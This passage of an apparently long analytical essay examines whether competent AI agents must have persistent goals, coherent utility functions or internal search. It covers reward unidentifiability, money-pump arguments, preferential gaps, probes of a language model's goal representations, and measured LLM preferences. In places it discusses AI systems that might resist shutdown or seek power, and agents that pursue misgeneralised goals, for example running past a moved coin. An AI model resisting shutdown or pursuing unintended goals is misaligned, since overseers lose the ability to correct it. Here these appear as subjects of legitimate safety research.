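The proved result closest to a persistent goal is a corollary of Nayebi's about *regimes*, hidden conditions that change which bets are right. For example, a building might lock its inner doors at night. A robot in a windowless corridor sees the same closed door at noon and midnight, but it should bet on "push, then see the next room" only during the day. To bet correctly, it has to use something it observed earlier.

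The corollary concerns two histories and a test drawn at random. It bounds the probability that the histories come from different regimes, that the test calls for opposite bets with a margin of at least g, and that the agent's memory is nevertheless in the same state after both histories. If the average regret is d, this probability is at most 2d/c(g). For d = 0.02 and g = 0.4, the bound is 0.045. The bound falls to zero as the regret does.

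Nayebi interprets this as pressure to develop persistent internal variables that resemble the functional building blocks of emotion. In animals, states such as hunger or fear change behaviour across many tasks at once, and an agent that faces a mixture of regimes might need something with a similar role. Nayebi presents this as a claim about how the agent is organised, not about whether it feels anything.

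The mathematics supports a weaker claim. The corollary assumes that bets reverse only when the regimes differ, and the memory theorem then gives the result directly. So the agent still only has to remember enough to distinguish histories that call for different predictions. The corollary does not require it to seek or avoid any regime. The robot can keep track of whether it is night without preferring day to night, whereas hunger both registers an empty stomach and makes an animal look for food, even in the middle of something else.

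It doesn't require a lasting variable either. The information must come from earlier in the history, but an agent that keeps the whole history could work out the regime again for each test. A language model could do this by rereading its transcript.

Even if the regime looks more like a goal, it may be the customer's goal rather than the assistant's. Suppose a customer wants tea on some days and coffee on others, and hints at which early in the conversation. An assistant that has to predict which drink the customer will accept must then remember what the customer wants. A competitor trying to drive away the café's customers would need to remember the same thing.

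### Why behaviour leaves goals open

Richens and colleagues can recover a predictive model because the tester chooses the goal and can change it. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning can't choose the goal because they are trying to find it, usually as a reward function over states or actions. Even if they know the environment and the policy perfectly, many reward functions fit the policy.

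*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Both explanations predict the same moves in this maze. They can predict different moves in a maze with different walls, and one such maze might reveal that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

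No experiment can remove all of the ambiguity. An agent whose reward is the same everywhere has no reason to prefer any action, so any behaviour is consistent with a constant reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states also lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability, and regard the choice of scale as no more important than the choice between dollars and cents. They call the ambiguity about y *experimental*, because further experiments can remove it.

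Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. One source is *potential shaping*, which adds to the reward for each step a term

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. Take γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in a corridor and 0 elsewhere. The new reward function pays 9 for entering the corridor, charges 1 for every step spent there and charges 10 for leaving. For a robot that starts outside, these always cancel. Entering and leaving at the next step, for instance, gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Someone reading the new reward function might conclude that the robot cares about corridors, but its best policy is the same as before.

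Another source of ambiguity matters more for safety. If a push opens a door 30% of the time, a reward of 10 per opening has the same expected value as a reward of 3 per push. A robot that aims to open doors and a robot that aims only to push them therefore behave identically until that probability changes, for example because someone oils the hinges or bolts the door. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, which is true here only if the door stays the same.

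All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It treats a policy as the output of a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, good or bad. Any reward function then fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. A program that wins every game of counters might want to win and plan well, or it might equally want to lose and always pick the worst move for losing.

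Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help to identify an agent's goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a pair that explains the policy can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But some useless pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always outputs the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else. Reversing the reward function in any pair, and making the planner act against it, gives the same policy and adds only two minus signs. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a language can be designed to make any chosen explanation short, and "reasonable"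 has no settled definition. The argument is still a serious obstacle to any proof that infers goals from behaviour using only a preference for simplicity.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, where an observer has little evidence besides behaviour. With a trained network, researchers can also examine the internals. Finding one component that scores outcomes and another that picks the action with the highest score would be good evidence against explaining the network's behaviour by a planner that ignores its reward. Behaviour could not provide that evidence, so a theorem about goals would have to assume something about the mechanism as well as about performance.

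### Assumptions that make a goal identifiable

With strong enough assumptions, behaviour does reveal a goal. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states, and an agent that behaves optimally in every resulting environment. The experimenter first finds the agent's favourite state by offering choices between pairs of states, which halves the candidates in each experiment, and finds its least favourite in the same way. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent values a state at 0.7, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, it takes the gamble only when the chance of the best state is above 70%. Each experiment tests all the remaining states at once and halves the range in which each value could lie. With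 100 states, about 21 experiments are enough to find every value to within 0.01.

Like these experiments, Nayebi's threshold bets compare something unknown with a lottery of known odds. But the bets hold the environment fixed and use a goal written by the tester, whereas these experiments change the environment and require the agent's own goal to stay the same.

Results from a single environment are much less accurate. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. They tried a standard method on many mazes, one at a time, with many settings. Even the best combination of maze and settings gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square's reward.

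According to Arghal and colleagues, identification by experiment requires an agent that sees the whole state, maximises its reward optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Without them, the inference can fail. For example, an agent that doesn't realise a wall is gone won't take the new short route to y, and the observer will wrongly conclude that y is worthless. Arghal and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that gaps between an agent's internal model and its actual environment strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals.

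Many methods replace optimality with the weaker assumption that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning it makes mistakes at random and makes worse mistakes less often. This is enough to rule out the program that wants to lose and always wins. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that the assumption gives bad answers when mistakes are systematic, because the method treats a repeated mistake as a preference.

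A necessity theorem starts by assuming that the system is competent. That assumption is enough when the system is given its goals, but it is circular when the theorem is meant to show that the system has a persistent goal of its own. Regret measures success at a goal, so the tester must already know the system's own goal to say that its regret is low.

Knowing what developers rewarded in training may also help identify a model's goal, but Levine warns that a model trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when its surroundings change after training. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward during training fitted both "get the coin" and "get to the end", just as the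 first maze fitted two accounts of y. According to Levine, no theory yet predicts an agent's effective goal from its training.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Researchers have also tried to measure how goal-directed a system is without determining what is inside it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. As Arghal and colleagues describe it, the measure depends on how well a proposed utility function predicts the agent's behaviour. It therefore measures ascribed goals. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), argue that behavioural measures have problems when goals are vague or coarse, under uncertainty, and when several agents interact.

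A further problem is that weak systems look aimless. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier work, including MacDermott's, for failing to separate goal-directedness from ability. They compare a model with the best it could do given its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score within its abilities − random score).

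For example, suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a tower 15 cm high on average. A model measures blocks well enough to average 17 cm, but actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measured badly but made full use of its measuring skill would score 1, even if its towers were short.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, whose heights they could measure with a typical error of 10%. The researchers estimated each ability from a separate subtask, such as stating the height of one block, then gave the models larger tasks that combined several abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once,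 wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Most models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models' ranking was similar across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

Competence forces goal-directedness in this sense almost by definition. An agent with zero regret gets a full score, because no policy within its abilities could do better. Everitt and colleagues suggest that models may fall short of a full score because developers trained them to keep their answers brief or to finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. That would be a persistent goal, or at least a persistent habit. But their measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish a model pursuing something else from one that is just careless.

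### Looking for goals inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, and searched its internals for goal information. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for the walls, its position and the goal, and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floors to mazes. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest.

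The researchers then trained *probes*, small separate networks that try to read information from a model's internal activations. Given the activations just before the model started reasoning and the coordinates of a square, the probe had to identify what was in that square. It was right about 70% of the time overall. It labelled the true goal square as the goal in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. When it had to pick a single square, its choice was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on the largest grids. The first probe's overall accuracy peaked at 76% on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe reached 39%. After the model had reasoned about its move, the first probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

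The activations therefore carry the approximate location of the goal. A goal representation must also influence what the model does, and the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers rebuilt the model's apparent map of each grid from the probe's output and found that 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map. However, 87% were optimal on the true grid, so the rebuilt map predicts the moves slightly worse than the real one. The model's mistakes on the true grid are more informative, because on average 58% of them were optimal on the rebuilt map. Some of these matches will be coincidences, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open floor.

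A direct test of whether an internal variable causes behaviour is to change the variable and see whether the behaviour follows. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt by copying in activations from grids where they had moved the goal or the agent. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or at the last position before the answer. Replacing them at the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid, and replacing them at the last position is close to overwriting its decision, so neither isolates a variable that stands for the goal. The study therefore supports the thin result, that a competent system carries information about its given goal, but leaves open whether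 the variable the probes read guides the model.

Its most suggestive evidence about persistent goals was behavioural. In some grids the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model collected that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it.

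Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress the association. This influence persists across instructions, but it may be only a reflex triggered by the word "key". Two changes to the grid would help tell a reflex from a goal. If the attraction disappears when researchers give the object a meaningless name, it was probably a response to the word. If the model detours to reach the object under any name, and finds a new route when a wall blocks the old one, a persistent goal becomes the better explanation.

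## Whether competence forces a utility function

A tester can use a coherence argument without knowing a system's goal, by checking whether the system's choices are consistent with each other. The usual version of the argument has three steps. If a system's preferences violate certain axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Training and competition remove systems that suffer such losses. The remaining systems must therefore satisfy the axioms, which means they act as if they maximise expected utility.

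Elliott Thornley notes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that people who make this argument usually go on to suggest that such systems will seek power and resist shutdown. Every step is open to challenge, and so is the meaning of the conclusion.

### A money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. An associate professorship would pay $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the prestige outweighs $500, but prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The dean offers to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, then the assistant one for the associate one, then the associate one for the full one, charging $20 each time. The candidate accepts each trade and ends up with the original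 offer, $60 poorer.

This pump fails if the candidate knows which offers are coming. Anyone who takes the associate post will then pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second trade means ending up in the original job, $60 poorer. The candidate would rather have the assistant post and be $20 poorer, and so declines the second trade.

The dean can exploit even a candidate who plans ahead by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the conversation for $20, leaving the candidate with the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers a free swap to the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, a free swap to the assistant post. Refusing all three offers would let the candidate keep the full professorship for free. But the candidate would accept the last offer, so the second is a choice between the associate and assistant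 posts, and the candidate would accept that offer as well. The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship for $20 and the associate post for free, and the candidate pays the $20.

### From axioms to utilities

Avoiding cycles is not enough to guarantee a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise.

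- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and Y to qX + (1 − q)Z.

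Losses don't appear in the theorem, so getting from "suffers no sure loss" to "maximises expected utility" requires a money pump for each axiom. Gustafsson defends one for every axiom except continuity, for which he defends an argument that is almost a money pump. Thornley points out that, apart from the argument for completeness itself, these arguments all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

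The complete class theorem does concern losses. A policy is dominated if some other policy does better in at least one set of circumstances and worse in none. By the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every set of circumstances a positive probability. For example, suppose a robot scores 5 for taking the stairs and 4 for waiting, while taking the corridor scores 10 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked. Taking the stairs is the best choice if the robot thinks the corridor is probably blocked. Waiting is dominated because taking the stairs always scores higher, so no beliefs could justify it.

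The theorem does link waste to expected utility, but it assumes the scores. It also assumes complete and transitive preferences over what happens in each set of circumstances, and derives something like beliefs. So it can't show that a system must have such preferences.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's main objection is that no good money-pump argument supports completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids.

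In the obvious pump, a person who has the egg and a dollar can swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Someone with the gap might accept both trades and lose a dollar, but their preferences do not force them to accept either one. Thornley suggests they can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this rule, a person who has traded the egg and the dollar for the album keeps the album. Thornley argues that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers it will get, the rule protects it from every pump of this kind and never makes it act against a preference.

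Gustafsson's arguments assume that only the options still available should matter to a choice. Thornley's rule violates that assumption because it also depends on options that are no longer available. This may be a fair objection to the rule as a standard of rationality, but a necessity theorem needs *every* competent system to satisfy the axiom. A system that remembers what it turned down loses nothing by following the rule, so a performance condition can't exclude such a system.

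Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the objection into theorems. Petersen's rule has the agent choose among acceptable plans, excluding any that are worse than a plan that was available earlier. Under this rule, an agent with gaps in its preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. *Let's look for coherence theorems* also gives a more precise version of the claim that every undominated strategy maximises utility, and proves that it is false in general.

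Petersen argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not fill them as it makes choices, even though each choice restricts later ones. One example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water. For agents that don't know what choices are coming, Petersen proves that no gaps close if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how many gaps can close.

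The dispute bears on Thornley's proposal to give AI systems a preferential gap between being shut down early and running for longer, so that they won't use resources to prevent or cause a shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) defines such gaps by behaviour. An agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random, and it has a preference if it always picks the same one. If coherence arguments did show that competent systems must have complete preferences, those systems could not keep these gaps.

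### Several utilities in one system

John Wentworth reached a similar conclusion about completeness in *Why Subagents?* (2019), arguing that a system with gaps in its preferences can act like a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose John scores mushroom pizza 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1, while David scores them 1, 2 and 3. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni because both prefer it. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices, because anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, even though pepperoni must have a higher utility than mushroom.

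Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of outcomes. Selection against waste would then favour *Pareto optimality* instead of a single utility function. Pareto optimality means that no available change would help one member without hurting another. Internal state creates such gaps in the preferences of real systems. A financial market can hold different portfolios at the same prices, depending on which traders became rich earlier, and its traders will not vote to redistribute their wealth. Wentworth left the case of uncertainty as an open problem.

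Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the committee can do better by signing a contract. Suppose that over many evenings it turns down ten swaps from mushroom to anchovy and twenty from anchovy to pepperoni. If it instead accepts all of the first kind and a random half of the second, it has anchovy as often as before, mushroom on ten fewer occasions and pepperoni on ten more. John and David each gain ten points, ignoring any effects on later offers. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with gaps like these in their preferences have an incentive to fill them, and so to become utility maximisers.

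Wentworth and Lorell present this as an informal argument and list several weaknesses. The most important is that the members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A committee that could foresee both swaps could accept them without a contract, and Petersen's theorems cover agents with that kind of foresight. But Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, or the process that adjusts a network during training, could do the planning for a short-sighted system. That plausibly describes some trained models, and it is a reason to expect training to close some gaps, though only those that reduce performance on the training tasks. It doesn't show that every competent system lacks gaps.

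### Utilities over whole histories

Rohin Shah's objection would apply even if every competent system satisfied all four axioms. Any policy maximises *some* utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of what the system observed and did. One such function assigns 1 to each action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. The same construction makes goals hard to recover from behaviour. The candidate who pays the dean $60 also maximises a utility function, one that gives high utility to going round in circles. Describing a system as a maximiser therefore doesn't distinguish one that pursues outcomes from one that twitches at random.

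Gustafsson considers a version of this escape, in which the candidate treats "the full professorship when I could have kept it for free" as a different outcome from the full professorship. If people could always divide outcomes this finely, no sequence of choices would count as irrational. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. That may work for a theory of rational choice, but training doesn't enforce rules about what it is rational to care about.

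For a trained system, a more useful assumption is that it does not value some resource, such as money, energy or time, for its own sake. Then paying $60 to get back to the starting point is a loss, and training on a score that deducts the $60 will discourage it. The assumption is often reasonable, since developers often reward results and penalise wasted steps. But it is already a claim about what the system values, which the argument was supposed to establish. It also limits the conclusion to outcomes that the system can trade against the resource. *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (Wentworth, 2021) makes the related point that coherence theorems give utilities only over outcomes on which an agent can bet, while researchers often write utility functions over entire states of the world.

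Critics of Shah mostly accept the logic but dispute how much follows from it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the coherence arguments still give a reason to expect pressure towards goal-directedness. Such pressure could matter a great deal in practice, but it would support a selection theorem, not a necessity theorem.

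### How much incoherence low regret allows

Training removes incoherence only if it worsens the model's performance during training. Cyclic preferences over jobs won't do that if nobody offers the model the dean's trades. Most existing selection theorems, as Wentworth notes, concern exact optimality. They show that a system that doesn't fit the description is strictly worse in some way. Trained models are nearly always somewhat worse than the best possible, so an approximate theorem would have to establish how much incoherence is compatible with a given amount of regret.

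For cycles, a simple bound follows if the tester has a score for each outcome. Take three outcomes with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and a system that always chooses the same way between any two of them. Its choices can form a cycle in two directions. In one direction, its only mistake is to choose 0.2 over 0.9, which costs 0.7. In the other, it chooses 0.6 over 0.9 and 0.2 over 0.6, which costs 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Either way, the three choices together lose exactly the gap between the best and worst outcomes. So if the average loss over all pairs of outcomes is L, then

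share of triples that form a cycle with a gap of at least s ≤ 3L/s.

If the average loss is 0.01, at most 10% of triples can be cycles with a gap of 0.3 or more. Cycles add almost nothing to the average loss when their outcomes have nearly equal scores or rarely come up.

This bound is easy to prove because it assumes so much. It measures losses by the tester's scores, so a low loss shows that the system's choices mostly agree with the tester's ranking. A system that ranked options perfectly consistently, but in the opposite order, would have a very high loss. The bound also doesn't cover gambles, and the completeness, independence and continuity axioms are all about preferences between gambles.

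It is unclear whether anyone has published a general bound on how far a system with low regret can depart from maximising expected utility. In one variant of their result, Richens and colleagues recover an agent's own beliefs even when the agent is imperfectly consistent, but they don't recover its utilities.

### Acting as if and actually consulting

Suppose a delivery robot can take the stairs or the lift. It stores a value of 10 for a fast delivery, 8 for a slow one and −4 for a broken parcel. The lift is slow and safe, while the stairs are fast but break 20% of fragile parcels. For a fragile parcel, the robot calculates 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 for the stairs and 8 for the lift, and takes the lift. For other parcels it takes the stairs. A second robot follows the rule "lift if fragile, otherwise stairs". The robots have the same policy, so both act as if they maximise the same utility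 function, but only the first contains that function and uses it to choose. An engineer could make the first robot carry fragile parcels up the stairs by lowering the value of a slow delivery from 8 to 7, but would have to change the second robot's rule, because it stores no such value.

Coherence theorems can't distinguish the two robots, because they are *representation theorems*, which establish only that a certain description fits an agent's preferences. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, derives both an agent's beliefs and its utilities from its preferences. Beliefs and utilities can be fitted even to the random policy that Richens and colleagues mention, because if every outcome has the same utility, random choice maximises expected utility under any beliefs.

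Savage's theorem requires a preference ordering over all available actions, but a policy reveals only which one ranks first. The subagents argument has the same limitation as the theorems it amends, because a committee of subagents can fit a system's choices without corresponding to separate parts inside the system.

### Preference coherence in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how coherent language models' preferences are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

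To these frequencies they fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average μx and variance σx², and y likewise, then

probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.18, x should win 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single list of averages and variances accounts for most of the choices.

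Larger models had more decisive preferences, and a utility function fitted those preferences better. The chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a system that chooses between each pair by tossing a coin. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense.

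The low rate of cycles is striking because nobody deliberately trained the models to rank outcomes as different as parrots and property rights. But transitive choices over fixed outcomes establish only a ranking. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same ranking as 1, 2 and 100, and only choices between gambles can distinguish them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat expected utility as a separate property. Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide incoherence. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so the method records it as indifferent even though it is responding to the order.

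*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) addresses this second problem. It distinguishes coherence about economic content, on which the models behave like textbook rational agents, from invariance to features that should be irrelevant to the choice. It also shows how easily a utility description can fit. A language model scores every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. When the model has to answer with a single label, this conversion follows the same formula as a standard economic model of choice, with the scores as utilities. For instance, scores of 2 for "A" and 1 for "B" give "A" a probability of 73%. In a thin sense, then, every language model contains and uses utilities. But these scores belong to labels in one prompt. They would reflect a utility function over outcomes only if an outcome's score stayed consistent when its label, its wording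 and the alternatives changed.

Another concern is that Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured *stated* preferences, which a model expresses when asked, rather than *revealed* preferences, which show in what it does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies choices between real tasks for this reason. It reports that Yamin and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of preference in a concurrent study, found only moderate coherence within models. It also reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' work by using their preferences as incentives, with no reliable effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test the link between measured utilities and behaviour instead of assuming it, partly because Xu and colleagues had found that models often endorse one position and then act inconsistently with it.

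These results make it doubtful that the fitted utilities guide much of what models do outside the questionnaire. Even if later models were perfectly coherent in both words and actions, this would still be a finding about their policies. Mazeika and colleagues also make a claim about mechanism, that models form internal structures through which they rank outcomes. To support it, researchers would have to find those values inside the network and show that changing them changes the model's choices, as with the first delivery robot. The choices alone can't settle the matter, because a table with a stored answer for each of the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes could reproduce a model's ranking without assigning a value to any outcome.

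## Whether competence forces search

A robot that can rank outcomes still needs a way to find a series of actions that leads to the best one. Many people expect capable systems to do this by search. Whether they use search matters for safety because a system that searches can reach a goal by a route that its developers never saw during training.

### What counts as search

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* defines a search process as a part of the system that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. This definition is broader than brute-force search, which lists every possible action and scores the results. The search process must be largely isolated from the rest of the system. Apart from receiving the goal and returning the plan, it can only query a predictive model. Stray influences don't matter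 if they are just noise.

A satnav's route finder fits this definition. It takes an address and uses the map to find a route. The screen and the voice use only the route, so an engineer could install a different route finder without changing either. The satnav also shows why search needn't be brute force. With three roads to choose from at every junction, a trip through 20 junctions has about 3.5 billion possible routes. But a route finder that records the quickest way to each junction as it goes has to consider each road in the area only about once.

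Systems can also reach goals without search, for example by using a *heuristic*, a simple rule that works without predicting what will happen. In a maze with no loops, a robot that keeps its right hand on the wall will visit every square. A 10 × 10 maze like this has 100 squares and 99 openings between them. The robot goes through each opening at most twice before returning to its start, so it reaches any square within 198 steps. It needs no map or advance information about where the exit is.

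The wall-follower has zero regret if it only has to reach the exit eventually, but it will usually fail if it has to take the shortest route. Competence at the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues also doesn't require search, since the robot can choose its button by comparing two numbers and then wander at random.

A network can also learn to output good plans without searching for them. Developers might run a slow search program on millions of chess positions and train a network to reproduce its choices. The network may then recognise a good move in a new position because the position resembles ones it was trained on, much as an experienced player does.

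### The case for necessity

The best argument that competence requires search starts from the variety of situations a system must handle. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 100 doors, any of which may be locked on a given day. There are about 10^30 combinations of locked doors, far too many for the robot to store a route for each. It could instead store a map and a procedure for working out a route from the map, the day's locked doors and the destination. If the robot has little memory and still does well on nearly every combination, it seems that it must contain something like that procedure. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* expects a proof to rely partly on arguments about compression.

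A reader's comment on that post gives an example of efficiency pushing a system towards search. A computer builds simple robots, sends them out to collect a resource, and each day makes more copies of the previous day's best performers. It improves slowly, and it is hard to say where its model or its planning is. To speed it up, an engineer has it learn from video to predict how well any robot design would do, then search for the design with the best prediction. The faster version clearly has a predictive model and a search process. But the commenter suspected that combining the two is just one way to organise information for action, and one that human engineers happen to have settled on.

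The early steps of the argument are the strongest. A system of limited size can't store a separate answer to every problem if there are enough problems, so it has to compute some answers. But a system can compute an answer without searching for one. A pocket calculator does this when it adds numbers that nobody has added before, and the remainder program does it when it plays the counter game, whatever the size of the pile.

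The next step assumes that no simple rule solves the problems. Whether that is true depends on the environment and is hard to tell in advance. Someone who knew only the rules of the counter game might well think that good play requires planning many moves ahead. A simple rule also doesn't have to work every time. If 95% of a robot's mazes have no loops and it has no deadline, wall-following gives it an average regret of at most 0.05, even if it fails in all the others.

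Even if a policy encodes a predictive model, it doesn't follow that the computation uses one. A system can solve a translated version of its problem instead. For example, a program that schedules exams so that no student has two at once can draw a dot for each exam, join two dots if any student takes both exams, and colour the dots so that joined dots have different colours. Each colour then becomes a time slot. The program searches through colourings without predicting anything about students.

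Finally, the argument assumes that one shared procedure is the most efficient way to handle every goal. This is plausible when the goals are similar, such as finding routes through one building, but a system with very different tasks might do better with several specialised procedures. Even a shared procedure need not be isolated from the rest of the system. Alex Flint points out in a comment that an algorithm can mix modelling and planning so thoroughly that neither is a separate part of it.

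### Separate information without separate modules

One of Nayebi's corollaries seems to offer the missing isolation, because its subject is *informational modularity*. It concerns tests that fall into separate blocks, such as one block about finding the charger and another about handling parcels. Like the corollary about regimes, it limits the chance that a test calls for opposite bets, with a margin of at least g, after two histories that leave the agent's memory in the same state. But it does so for each block separately. If p is the share of all tests that come from a block, and d is the average regret over all tests, then

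chance ≤ 2d / (p × c(g)), with c(g) = 4g/(1 + 2g) as before.

For d = 0.01 and g = 0.25, the bound is 0.06 for a block that makes up half of the tests and 0.6 for one that makes up a twentieth. Nayebi shows that the chance falls to zero in every block as the regret falls to zero, so the agent can't be good at one kind of task by forgetting what it needs for another.

But an agent can satisfy the corollary without storing the two kinds of information separately. Suppose a robot has to remember whether the charger is on the left or the right, and whether its parcel is fragile or sturdy. It could store a single number, with 1 for left and fragile, 2 for right and sturdy, 3 for left and sturdy, and 4 for right and fragile. This number distinguishes all four cases, so it fully meets the corollary's condition, but no part of it records only the charger's position. The corollary also covers only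 what the agent remembers. A theorem about search would have to show that the agent handles its goals in a separate part, and the proof doesn't address how the agent computes its choice from its memory.

### The difficulty of ruling out other computations

A theorem could add limits on size and speed to its performance condition, which would exclude lookup tables as too large and brute force as too slow. It would then have to prove that every efficient way of doing the task involves search, including ways that nobody has thought of. Computer scientists call a result of this kind a *lower bound*.

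Experts can be wrong about which methods are possible. The school method for multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers uses about a million single-digit multiplications. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could use substantially fewer steps as numbers grow. Within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a method that needs only 59,049 single-digit multiplications for numbers of that length.

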